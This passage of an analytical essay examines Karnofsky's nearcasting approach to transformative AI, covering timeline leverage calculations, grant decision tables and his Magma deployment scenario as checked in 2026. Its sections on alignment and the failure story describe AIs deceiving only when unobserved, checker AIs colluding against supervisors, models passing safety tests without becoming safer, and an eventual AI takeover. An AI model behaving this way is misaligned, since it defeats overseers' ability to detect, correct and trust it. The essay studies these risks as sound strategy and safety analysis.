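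Generalising from one large decision can also go wrong. If twenty releases each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. A company that had learned from Magma's case to stop any release with a risk above 5% would approve all twenty. But unlike Magma, which has no chance to learn from its mistakes, the company would have nineteen chances before the last release.

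### It gives us a base for comparison

Karnofsky wants to first find the best actions for a world like today's, then ask how the future will differ and whether those differences change the advice. He later compared this to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

Starting from a world like today's works well when the resulting advice can be corrected for later differences. Suppose a nearcaster recommends that outside inspectors check the leading company's security. If a government runs the leading project by 2035, the inspections will need different inspectors and perhaps a new law, but the reason for them will be the same. Advice to win the trust of the three executives who will make the decision can't be corrected this way, because all three may have left by 2035.

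A nearcast could start from another world, but people can look up the facts about today's. Two nearcasters who disagree about Magma can at least check how large real companies' leads are. The benefit depends, though, on then working out how the plan should change for other worlds. Someone who stops after the near case has a plan for only one world, and its detail makes it tempting to use in others.

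### Repetition gives some feedback

Karnofsky suspects that we would learn more by repeatedly asking what to do if transformative AI is just around the corner than by refining one scenario in which it is thirty years away. The answers will change as the world changes, and people can compare them.

A comparison like this can show what the advice depends on. If a nearcaster recommends a long delay for testing in one year and a short one four years later, the reason may be that the leading company's advantage has shrunk, which anyone can check. But the comparison doesn't show that either recommendation was right. Even if the two agree, the nearcaster may have made the same mistake twice, so it would help to have several people write nearcasts independently. The next section looks at how well Karnofsky's own nearcasts have held up.

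### Probability times leverage

Karnofsky thinks advance preparation is especially valuable if transformative AI arrives soon, because people will have little time to react. Early arrival is also more likely to take the world by surprise. The few people already paying attention would then do a larger share of the total work, so each of them would have more influence.

Call the amount by which one more unit of effort today improves the outcome in a given world the leverage in that world. Then

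value of preparing for a world = P(world) × leverage in that world.

If p is the probability of the near world, preparing for it is the better choice when

p × L(near) > (1 − p) × L(later), or equivalently L(near) / L(later) > (1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.2, near-case work is justified only if the near world has more than four times the leverage of the later one. The stakes must therefore be high enough to make up for the near world's lower probability.

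The figure of 0.2 is close to Ord's own estimate, about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. Others now give much higher estimates. In autumn 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project responded by giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. At 35%, the near world needs about 1.9 times the leverage of the later one. At 50%, it needs only slightly more leverage than the later one, and at 65% it needs a little over half as much.

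The formula assumes that work aimed at one world is useless in the other, but in practice some of it carries over. Suppose near-case work is worth 2 in the near world and 0.6 in the later one, while later-case work is worth 0.1 in the near world and 1 in the later one. With p = 0.2, near-case work has an expected value of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88, and later-case work has 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82. Near-case work now has the higher expected value, even though its leverage in its own world is only twice that of later-case work in the later world. One reader who replied to Ord argues that work on short timelines transfers well to longer ones and that the reverse is less true in practice.

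### Is leverage really higher if AI comes soon?

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they present as a rough note. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

MacAskill and Taylor accept that if transformative AI arrives in 2027, fewer people will be working on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher. But money, researchers and knowledge all grow by compounding, and they would have less time to grow. The effective altruism movement, which supplies some of the money and people for AI safety, has grown by something like 10–25% a year, a rate that would make it between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. New organisations take years to become useful, and so do the students whom outreach persuades to enter the field.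 MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the version of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a point that the usual argument leaves out: preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. It therefore multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover, which it estimates in its appendix. Each probability in the table below assumes that AI has not taken over and that the world has avoided the failures in the rows above it.

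| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| good enough values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| avoiding later failures in reflecting on values or combining them | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
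| all four (product) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

MacAskill and Taylor roughly agree on the ratio between the years, which is all that matters here, although MacAskill is four or five times as pessimistic. The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. If the 2027 world is also only a quarter as likely as the 2035 world, they would need to cut it by about five to six points.

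Both consider 2045 worse than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the appendix gives 0.14, so the gap between her 2035 and 2045 figures is slightly smaller than it appears.) Taylor calls some of her inputs "illegible guesses", and the products are no more reliable than those inputs. They do show that the value of a future without a takeover could plausibly shift the answer by half, which is much less than the effect of changing the chance of early arrival from 20% to 50%.

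Forethought's recommendations vary by audience. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most leverage if timelines are short. Funders probably have more leverage if transformative AI arrives closer to 2035, because money takes longer to use well and a slower takeoff might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control. People trying to improve a future without a takeover should probably focus on timelines longer than ten years.

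Ord adds an example from his own work, writing a book, which he reckons takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He used to think there was no longer time for one. But if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, a new book keeps 80% of its expected value. A slow project that is twice as good as the alternative is still better after a 20% cut. He accepts that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

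The reader who defended short timelines against Ord put a 25% chance on AI research being fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader argued that work on short timelines has higher leverage because these scenarios are neglected and dangerous, but also because it is easier to aim at a situation in which less has changed, and because people think more practically about things that are close. Karnofsky's claim that the near case is easy to picture is therefore also a reason why work on it may be more productive.

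People who agree about when transformative AI is likely to arrive can still disagree about where effort would make the most difference. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two arguments with opposite conclusions. If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, so effort should go to preparing for that case. If the risk is very high, the worlds that humanity might survive are mostly ones where transformative AI arrives late, so effort should go to those worlds instead.

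In a simple model, a fixed amount of effort changes the odds of catastrophe by a small, fixed proportion. Its effect on the probability of catastrophe, r, is then proportional to r × (1 − r), which is greatest when r is 50%. Two people who both think AI is more dangerous if it comes soon can therefore disagree about when effort has more leverage. Someone who puts the risk at 40% if AI comes soon and 5% if it comes later gets values of 0.24 and 0.0475, so effort has about five times as much leverage if AI comes soon. Someone who puts the risks at 97% and 70% gets 0.029 and 0.21, so effort has only about a seventh as much leverage if AI comes soon.

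The case for higher leverage in the near world therefore holds for some people and some estimates of risk. MacAskill and Taylor give nearcasting fairly strong support, because they list detailed plans based on techniques already available among the most useful things on short timelines. It is less clear that a funder should spend most of its money on the world the nearcast describes, which matters because Karnofsky was looking for a way to decide on grants.

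### Why the scenario implies a fast takeoff

Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can develop something like PASTA within about a year. Yet the world has changed fairly little. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it can't fully automate science, and the economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. If PASTA then transforms the world, it must do so very quickly.

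Karnofsky says this is a key way reality will probably differ from his scenario, though he still expects a much faster transition than most people imagine.

A slower takeoff would change more than Magma's schedule. AI that falls short of PASTA would have time to spread through companies and governments, so the world in which PASTA finally arrived would no longer be much like today's. The probability that belongs in the leverage formula is therefore the probability that the AI arrives early and abruptly:

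P(early) × P(abrupt | early).

Someone might think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving early and, if it does, a 40% chance of arriving abruptly. That person gives the nearcast's world a 20% chance, and again needs the fourfold advantage in leverage. Even a well-founded forecast of short timelines doesn't by itself make Karnofsky's scenario likely.

His main defence is that worlds where transformative AI comes sooner probably have faster takeoffs. MacAskill and Taylor agree, for two reasons. First, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, transformative AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Second, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would probably come mostly from better software.

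*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that an early takeoff would be slower, because of hardware. A sudden advance in software has a larger effect when there is more computing power to run it on, and there may be less now than there will be later. The two arguments describe different causes, and both could be at work. Karnofsky's link between early arrival and fast takeoff is reasonable, but a nearcaster shouldn't treat it as settled.

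### If AI changes the economy first

Forethought describes two scenarios that differ in how much AI changes the world before an intelligence explosion. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces extremely advanced AI. This is close to Karnofsky's scenario. In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems first take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Some people become enormously rich while many lose their jobs, and research speeds up but still needs humans. The intelligence explosion begins only after these changes.

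Some conclusions depend heavily on whether there is a silent explosion or a turbocharged economy. After a silent explosion, the main decision-making institutions are much like today's, so a plan can name the agency or committee that should act. It also makes sense to leave most of AI's other effects until later, when superintelligent AI could help with them. In the turbocharged economy, those effects come first. Governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, different groups may be in power, and AI will be a far bigger political issue, so a nearcaster's plan to brief today's officials quietly would be of little use.

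Other conclusions hold with changes. In either case, someone has to make the most advanced systems safe. Preparing to automate safety research seems especially important before a silent explosion, because people would have so little time to do the research themselves, but a slower path would give the same preparation more time to produce results. A coordinated slowdown might be worth attempting before a silent explosion. In a turbocharged economy, work on laws for AI agents and on keeping power widely distributed would become urgent well before the final stage, and a planner using Karnofsky's scenario would have no reason to start on it.

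Forethought also considers a scenario in which AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together. People might then be able to coordinate on a large scale in ways they can't now, so plans that rely on present methods of reaching agreement would be much less useful. But if the same tools misled people, agreement could become harder.

Forethought finds the case for concentrating on the silent explosion weak, though it doesn't think doing so is clearly wrong. Today's AI already seems close to being able to change the economy, and technologies rarely advance in large jumps. Preparing for the earlier changes may also have more impact, because only people alive before them can do it, while more people and AI labour will be available for later problems. The order of events also isn't entirely fixed, so if a silent explosion is the most dangerous path, it could be worth speeding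 up AI tools that help people reason and coordinate so that they arrive first. A nearcaster who takes the world of the scenario as given won't consider that option.

### A decision table

A reader of Delaney's post liked its general arguments for short and long timelines but wanted to see specific actions considered in specific worlds. Under Karnofsky's caution frame, a funder might pay for work to build trust between the major powers, aiming for a later agreement to slow AI down, while under his competition frame another might pay to speed up an AI company whose leaders seem wise.

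Transformative AI may arrive soon or later, and alignment may be hard or easy, which gives four possible worlds. The payoffs below are illustrative, and zero means the grant makes no difference. The probabilities assume a 20% chance that AI arrives soon and a 30% chance that alignment is hard, regardless of timing.

| | Near, hard | Near, easy | Later, hard | Later, easy | Expected value | Greatest regret |
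|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6% | 14% | 24% | 56% | | |
| Caution: build trust for a slowdown | 4 | −2 | 6 | −1 | 0.84 | 8 |
| Competition: speed up a careful company | −8 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0.44 | 12 |

In these numbers, building trust helps most when alignment is hard, and helps more if there is time for an agreement to mature. Speeding up a company does great harm if alignment is hard and transformative AI is near. It does the most good if alignment is easy and transformative AI is near, because the company is then likely to be among those that build it, whereas by 2035 other companies may have taken its place.

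An action's regret in a given world is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available there. The caution grant's regret is greatest in the near, easy world, where it is 8 points because the grant loses 2 and the competition grant would have gained 6. The competition grant's regret is greatest in the near, hard world, where it does 12 points worse than the caution grant.

With a 20% chance of near arrival, caution has both the higher expected value and the smaller greatest regret. But a nearcaster who looks only at the near world would favor competition, which has an expected value of 1.8 there, compared with −0.2 for caution. In the later world, caution has 1.1 and competition 0.1. If the chance of near arrival is above one in three, competition has the higher expected value across both worlds. Caution still has the smaller greatest regret, because that measure ignores how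 likely the worlds are.

The choice also depends on how likely alignment is to be hard. If we consider only the near world, caution is the better choice only if that probability is above 40%. Including all four worlds lowers the threshold to about 27%. Someone who puts the probability at 30% will therefore choose a different grant depending on whether they consider only the near world or all four.

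If payoffs grow in proportion to spending, a funder could reduce the greatest regret to 4.8 by putting 60% of the money into caution and 40% into competition. The funder would then be paying some people to slow the race and others to speed it up, and their efforts may partly cancel out.

In *How to make the best of the most important century*, Karnofsky instead suggests looking for actions that help in any case. Besides research, he suggests helping governments become more thoughtful and inclusive, and getting more people who take the risks seriously into AI companies and governments. An action worth 1 in each of the four worlds would have an expected value of 1 and a greatest regret of 5, better than either grant on both measures. But improving a government takes time, and if the action achieved nothing in the near worlds, its expected value would fall to 0.8, slightly below the caution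 grant's.

### Relaxing the near assumption

Only the payoffs change in the table, but a later arrival would also change which actions are available and who could take them. In MacAskill and Taylor's 2035 world, AI at least as good as today's has had about a decade to spread through the economy. The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. They consider the two countries about equally likely to be ahead by 2045.

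Ord mentions other possible changes by 2035. An investment bubble could have burst and destroyed today's leading companies, China could have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips, and unemployment could be in double digits. Voters might then support regulation that no politician would propose now.

Building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if transformative AI comes later. So is supporting candidates for junior political office, who would have time to reach more powerful positions. Investing in today's leading companies becomes less attractive, because others may overtake them. Ord would also be less willing to compromise his values to please the people who run companies and governments today.

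He gives another reason for restraint, which the leverage formula leaves out. If AI safety advocates warn loudly about the next two years and nothing transformative happens, they may have less influence when something does. Some preparations for transformative AI arriving soon therefore reduce leverage if it arrives later, and a nearcaster should count that loss against them. The loss is small for a plan kept private but could be large for a public campaign built on a date.

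It may still be sensible to start with the near case. Delaney argues that switching from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, since people who find they have more time can use it to make a new plan. This is less true of building a community, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end. Mowshowitz thinks plans should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and include a fallback in case it doesn't.

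### Whether people can reason about such things at all

Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting is that people may be bad at any reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the knowledge humanity can be proud of has relied on observation and experiment, and he expects nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good natural science. He also expects each of them to look silly in some respects in hindsight.

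He thinks people should do more of it anyway. He thinks the evidence that people reason badly about the long-run future is weaker than commonly assumed, and adds that earlier futurists seldom used methods such as putting probabilities on their predictions. (A later section examines the evidence.) He is also wary of judging a whole style of thinking by its record. He says many valuable innovations came from people who took up a neglected question and tried to be reasonable about it. This is the weakest part of his answer, because we forget the neglected questions that led nowhere.

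His comparison with the weather is a better reply. As a rough guide, he trusts predictions about what a technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use or how they will live. For example, the spread of self-driving cars depends on regulators and on whether the cars are sufficiently better than the alternatives. But a technology that could do all the work of science would have enormous economic effects even by a modest estimate, so a forecaster needs to know much less about customers and regulators.

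The guide favours some assumptions in Karnofsky's own scenario over others. Misalignment would be a danger whether a company or a government trained the AI. But how long Magma can delay depends on its money and staff and on how cautious its competitors are, which are much harder to predict.

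## Karnofsky's nearcasts of 2022 and 2023, checked against 2026

Karnofsky wrote his main nearcasts between August 2022 and early 2023. He covered the alignment problem first, then the deployment problem, the question of when and how to build and use powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to building it. Later he wrote a story in which things go wrong, two in which they go right, and an argument that the world might avoid disaster even if it handles AI badly.

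### Magma's situation

Most of this work rests on five assumptions.

- Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within about a year.
- It would train the AI as in Cotra's scenario, by what she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks".
- It has more than six months but less than two years to reduce the risk of misalignment before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI.
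- Nobody understands much of what goes on inside the model. Researchers can decode parts of a large model, or all of a tiny one that they have deliberately kept simple.
- The economy is not yet growing explosively.

Karnofsky's third assumption is that a rival is unlikely to deploy anything comparable to Magma's first transformative system within two years. The scenario could go on for much longer than that, because Magma then tries to stay ahead.

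Karnofsky adds IAIA, an imaginary International AI Agency, to his scenario for the deployment problem. The name echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency's. IAIA tracks AI projects that might become transformative and acts against dangerous ones. It could be a private nonprofit that companies let in voluntarily, or a treaty body with legal powers. He mostly imagines that its influence comes from its reputation. It has excellent staff, and governments usually follow its recommendations because they are well argued. The US Congress might also authorise the executive branch in advance to act on them.

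Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both do what is best for humanity and trust each other to do so. He admits that this assumption is rather rosy, but he chose it because it brings out many strategies that might be possible. As a result, he has little to say about a reckless leading company or an inspectorate that its member states don't trust.

### The risk of acting and the risk of waiting

Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying an AI that turns out to be misaligned, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy a misaligned AI instead, which he calls inaction risk.

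To see how the two compare, let a be the probability that Magma's own AI causes a catastrophe, r the probability that somebody else's does if Magma stays out, and s the probability that somebody else's does even though Magma has deployed a safe AI to help prevent it. Deploying is the safer choice if

a + (1 − a) × s < r.

With r = 40% and s = 10%, Magma should deploy only if a is below one in three. Suppose a is 30% today. The total risk is then 37% if Magma deploys, slightly below the 40% if it never does. But suppose another six months of work would halve a to 15%, with a 10% chance that a rival deploys first and leaves the world with the 40% risk. Waiting would then reduce the total risk to 0.9 × 23.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 25%. On these invented numbers, waiting is by far the best choice, but Magma can wait only because it has a lead.

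A company could also use the formula to rationalize deploying, because it has to estimate how dangerous its rivals are, and a high enough estimate justifies almost anything. Karnofsky allows that Magma and IAIA might, as a last resort, favour deploying an AI with a real chance of being misaligned because others are about to deploy something worse. But he wants a high bar for that decision, since anyone in Magma's position will be inclined to think the world is better off if they go first.

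### Making the AI safer

Karnofsky wants Magma to spend its months mostly on methods researchers already knew in 2022. Magma should reward the AI as accurately as possible, so that the AI seldom scores well by doing something its supervisors would reject if they understood it. It should look for unusual situations where the AI behaves badly and train the AI on those. It should also study the AI's internal workings, have AIs check one another, and test the results intensively before relying on them.

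Magma would deliberately limit some of the AIs that do the checking. It might confine one to a narrow kind of task, or train it to care only about the near future, so that the AI has less ability or reason to deceive anyone. These limits would also make the AI less useful, so Magma would have to decide how much capability to give up.

Karnofsky dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem because he expects a series of alignment problems, one for each new level of capability. Magma makes a catastrophe as unlikely as it can for a particular system in a particular use, then uses that system to work on the next problem. A company's effort therefore matters as well as the cleverness of its methods, and it will have to make that effort under commercial pressure, without definite evidence that the danger is real.

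Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later helped write *AI 2027*, and the researcher Charlotte Siegmann examined these measures in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* (2022). They accepted the outline but doubted two of the hopes behind it.

One hope is debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judges who is right. Debate helps if a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose. Lifland and Siegmann saw little theoretical reason to expect debates to reliably favour the truth, and they hadn't found the experiments so far encouraging.

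The other hope is that even a small chance of catching deception might make an AI much less likely to deceive. For example, if an undetected deception gains the AI one extra point and supervisors catch 5% of deceptions, any penalty above 19 points means that deceiving lowers the AI's score on average.

Lifland and Siegmann reply that supervisors must almost never punish honest behaviour by mistake. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and the supervisors catch 5% of the deceptive answers but also wrongly penalise 1% of the honest ones. Then only about one penalty in 200 falls on a deceptive answer. At 19 points per penalty, the AI would mostly learn from these penalties to avoid honest answers that look suspicious.

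The supervisors must also be able to tell deception that is easy to catch from deception that is hard to catch. Otherwise, the AI can learn to give up only the deception that is easy to catch. A penalty may deter only an AI that wants reward for its own sake. An AI that has picked up some other goal in training might wait for a better opportunity to pursue it.

AIs that Magma uses to check one another could work together against their supervisors. Lifland and Siegmann think this is less likely if the AIs have very different designs, unrelated goals and few ways to communicate. Supervisors could also fix the total reward and divide it according to how many flaws each AI finds, so that one AI's gain is another's loss. Lifland and Siegmann couldn't say which of these precautions would work best, or whether Magma could control what goals its AIs end up with.

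### The deployment problem in three phases

**Phase 1** lasts until somebody has an AI that is both transformative and reliably safe. Magma's main job is to build one. It also needs strong security to protect its models from theft and to contain its own untrusted AI. It publishes evidence about how serious misalignment is and which safety methods work, for other companies to use.

Magma also makes deals with competitors, from sharing information to merging. A competitor that owns shares in Magma profits if Magma succeeds, so it has less reason to race. Karnofsky expected such deals to become easier once one company was clearly ahead than they were in 2022, when companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter in the end.

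Lifland and Siegmann propose taking these deals further by having the leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI turns out to be the most aligned, no matter who built it. They argue that alignment is partly luck, so the company that spends the most on safety may not end up with the safest AI. In their example, one company has a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned AI and another has a 4% chance. After testing its AI, the first company will more often than not conclude that the chance it is fully aligned is below 4%, and would then do better to let the other company try.

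Suppose, for example, that an aligned AI passes the tests 90% of the time and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. The first company's AI then passes 27% of the time overall (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), and a pass raises the chance that it is aligned from 10% to one in three. The other 73% of the time it fails, and that chance drops to about 1.4%. A company that had promised its investors to deploy whatever it built would deploy the AI even after it failed.

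IAIA spends this phase finding out how close each project is to dangerous AI and what safety work it is doing. It can endorse careful companies, which helps them recruit and might lead sellers of computing power to favour them. It can also recommend that governments penalise a project or shut it down. Magma and IAIA can both share insights that mainly make AI safer with everyone, but they should share insights that would also make AI more powerful only with companies that have shown they are cautious. Karnofsky leaves open who decides which companies those are.

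**Phase 2** begins when Magma has a transformative AI it can rely on, while less careful developers are still close behind. Magma uses the AI to find and fix security holes, to watch for signs of misaligned AI elsewhere, and to do research on aligning its successors. It also sells the AI widely, because a misaligned AI will find it harder to earn money or gain influence if safe AIs already do most of the profitable work.

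IAIA can now raise its standards. It might require every AI above a certain capability level to score as well on alignment tests as it would have if trained with the best known methods. Governments that want Magma's products might have to admit IAIA's inspectors first. Somebody also has to stop people from using aligned AI for harmful ends, a problem that Karnofsky says had received little attention compared with misalignment.

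The hope for this phase is that careful companies extend a small lead because they earn more and have better research assistants. Karnofsky gives three reasons why this may not happen. Safety methods may stop working on more capable AI. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous AIs can do catastrophic damage even if safe ones greatly outnumber them. Or careless developers may spend more.

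In that case he wants IAIA to press governments to suppress dangerous AI projects worldwide, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary. Whoever makes this request should already know the officials well. A government told that the technology is decisive and that others are about to have it could easily decide to build it faster.

**Phase 3** begins when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. The danger then comes mainly from people, some of whom may use advanced AI to seize and keep power. If several groups have a real chance of dominating the world, IAIA might broker a compromise between them, and Magma might support the coalition it considers best. If the world still consists of governments that mostly respect one another's borders, IAIA and Magma should both help people become more capable and more concerned for the good of everyone.

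Karnofsky's advice is least definite for phase 3 because nearcasting gets its detail from the imagined world's resemblance to the present. By then, several generations of AI may have helped to build their own successors, so little of that resemblance is left.

### One failure and two successes

In the failure story, AI companies pay little attention to any of this. They start with modest products such as automated customer service. The AIs sometimes give false or offensive answers, the companies train them to do better, and complaints fall. Some people conclude that the market takes care of safety, because nobody will buy an AI that misbehaves.

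The AIs then become about as useful to research teams as top scientists, and companies start giving them open-ended goals, such as designing a car that outsells every other. In more worrying incidents that follow, AIs deceive people to get good results. The companies again train the behaviour away, as far as anyone can tell, but in the story the AIs have learned to deceive only when nobody will find out.

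Karnofsky writes an argument between two employees. One has a chart showing that incidents have become extremely rare, and expects them to vanish as the models grow. The other points out that the chart would look the same if the AIs were getting better at hiding incidents. The optimist objects to every proposal because of the competition. Slowing down would let less careful companies lead, regulation would let other countries catch up, and better security would take too much time. The company goes ahead, as do all the others. By the time researchers can read enough of a model to find hints of power-seeking goals, AIs are helping to run companies, governments and armies. People disagree about what the hints mean, and the AIs eventually take over.

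The story warns about ambiguous evidence as well as greed, because the chart of falling incidents could mean that the AIs had improved or that they had become better at hiding bad behavior. Suppose someone considers the two explanations equally likely, and expects incidents to fall with 95% probability if the AIs had improved and 90% if they were hiding. After seeing incidents fall, that person should put the probability of real improvement at about 51%. A company could collect years of such charts and learn almost nothing about which explanation is right. It needs evidence that the two explanations predict differently, which is why Karnofsky values research into what happens inside the models.

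One of the two success stories has a fairly gradual takeoff and the other a more abrupt one. In both, a leading company and an organisation that sets standards and monitors compliance make many good decisions. Karnofsky considers it central to his most optimistic scenarios that cautious developers have the most advanced AI, and enough time to make it safer before incautious ones deploy anything comparable. Things also go much better if Magma's AI passes its key safety tests at the first attempt. If it fails, Magma can retrain it until it passes, but then can't be sure whether the AI has become safer or just better at passing tests.

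### Success without dignity

Karnofsky doesn't think such good decisions are strictly necessary. In an argument he calls "success without dignity", he assumes that the groups working on the risk of AI takeover barely grow or gain influence, and make no very surprising discoveries. He still puts the chance of avoiding takeover above 10%.

Karnofsky begins with AIs of roughly human ability, which he thinks might be very hard to align or might need hardly any work. He gives several reasons it could be easy. Companies may have ordinary commercial reasons to reward these AIs accurately. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may naturally do what its supervisor means. People might approve each step the AI takes, which leaves less room for deception than judging only the final result. And an AI may not need ambitious goals of its own to be very capable.

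If aligning these AIs is easy, safe ones will soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They can then work on the harder problem of managing the risks from more powerful AI. They might find an alignment method that needs few resources and keeps working as AI becomes more powerful, or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments act. They might also fix security holes so well that people can contain even a very capable misaligned AI. Karnofsky thinks any one of these might be enough.

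He answers three objections.

- AI may become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has aligned an AI of human ability. Karnofsky thinks this could happen but has seen no reason to put it above 50%. He does expect a takeoff that is explosive by historical standards, and he mentions an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson which implies that the gap between the two levels could be mere months. Even that, he says, could be enough for AIs of human ability to do a lot of work. The early growth might also come mostly from running more AIs of human ability, which would be less dangerous than making each one smarter.
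- Even human-level ability may require ambitious goals that nobody intended. He discussed this at length with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, and remained unconvinced that it is the likely outcome.
- A few misaligned AIs may be able to destroy a world that contains many more aligned ones. He considers this plausible but doesn't accept it as the default.

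Each of these objections seems less than 50% likely to him, but that doesn't make it likely that all three are wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that none is right is 0.6³, or about 22%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%. These figures fit Karnofsky's "above 10%" well, but not a much more optimistic reading of his argument. If the objections tend to be right or wrong together, the chance that none is right is higher.

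He also says that most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look chaotic from close up, and that a bed net with holes still stops some mosquitoes. But people learned how to fight smallpox over many outbreaks, and an AI takeover might leave nobody to learn from it. The comparison supports his view that imperfect measures can help, but gives less support to relying on them.

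Karnofsky concludes that many kinds of work improve the odds, so people need a "playbook" of useful actions more than a single plan. He lists alignment research, standards with monitoring, information security, and running a successful, careful AI company. He calls the last the trickiest, because such a company can do unlimited harm and outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders deserve trust. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned substantial shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason for caution about his recommendation to help a careful AI company, though they don't show that he is wrong.

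### How likely Magma is to succeed

Karnofsky's 10% is a lower limit for a world that makes little effort, whereas Lifland and Siegmann estimated the probability that Magma, in the situation he describes, avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. They also estimated how much a twofold change in the effort to reduce AI risk would affect the danger.

| | Magma avoids catastrophe | Range | Change in relative risk from a twofold change in effort | Range |
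|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 25% | 10–50% | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| Siegmann | 56% | 42–78% | 0.4% | 0.1–2% |

Relative risk usually means one risk divided by another. In that sense, doubling the effort would lower Lifland's estimated risk of catastrophe by 3%, from 75% to about 72.8%, and Siegmann's from 44% to about 43.8%. If they had meant percentage points, the results would be nearly the same, at 72% and 43.6%.

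These small effects challenge one of Karnofsky's arguments. He thinks the world is in a zone where things could go many ways, and that extra effort is therefore most valuable. But uncertainty makes effort more valuable only if the effort can affect the outcome. Lifland and Siegmann both put the risk in or near that zone, yet on Lifland's figures, doubling all the effort only moves the odds of catastrophe from 3:1 to about 2.7:1, and on Siegmann's it barely moves them.

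The effects can still be worth having. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, Siegmann's 0.18 percentage points correspond to about 14 million expected lives in a world of eight billion. That might be enough for someone deciding where to work, but it is too small to support the hope that more of the same effort will make Magma safe.

The two were more hopeful about trial and error than one would guess from these numbers. They compared it to the work of the Wright brothers, who solved some of the problems of controlling an aircraft through practical work. They thought methods that feel makeshift might lead to a better description of the alignment problem, and from there to a theoretical solution. They also warned that people take individual stories like this one too seriously, and said they would regret it if anyone mistook theirs for a promising plan.

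### The assumptions in 2026

Four years on, some of Karnofsky's assumptions describe the AI industry well and others don't.

| Assumption | Situation in 2026 | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI is about a year away | Some forecasters give roughly even odds for 2027; nobody knows | Closer than in 2022, still uncertain |
| Developers train by human feedback on diverse tasks | Reinforcement learning has grown greatly, and much of the feedback is automatic | Partly |
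| The leader can delay for 6 to 24 months | An informal poll suggested a lead of about three months | Probably too generous |
| Models are opaque | Researchers can explain some behaviour and find some hidden goals | Mostly |
| Growth is not yet explosive | AI speeds up AI research, but the economy grows at ordinary rates | Yes |
| The leading company is careful | OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some work | Partly |
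| IAIA exists | Two companies have promised to admit outside evaluators | Only in a weak form |

Magma's position is much easier to imagine now than it was in 2022. A company would be in roughly that position if its leaders agreed with the most confident forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who put the chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028 at 65%.

**Training.** In 2023, Karnofsky described the most capable models as having "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. He found this mixture reassuring because a model trained this way picks up human concepts and has few chances to be rewarded for deceiving its supervisors. He also guessed that the mixture would shift toward reinforcement learning and become less reassuring.

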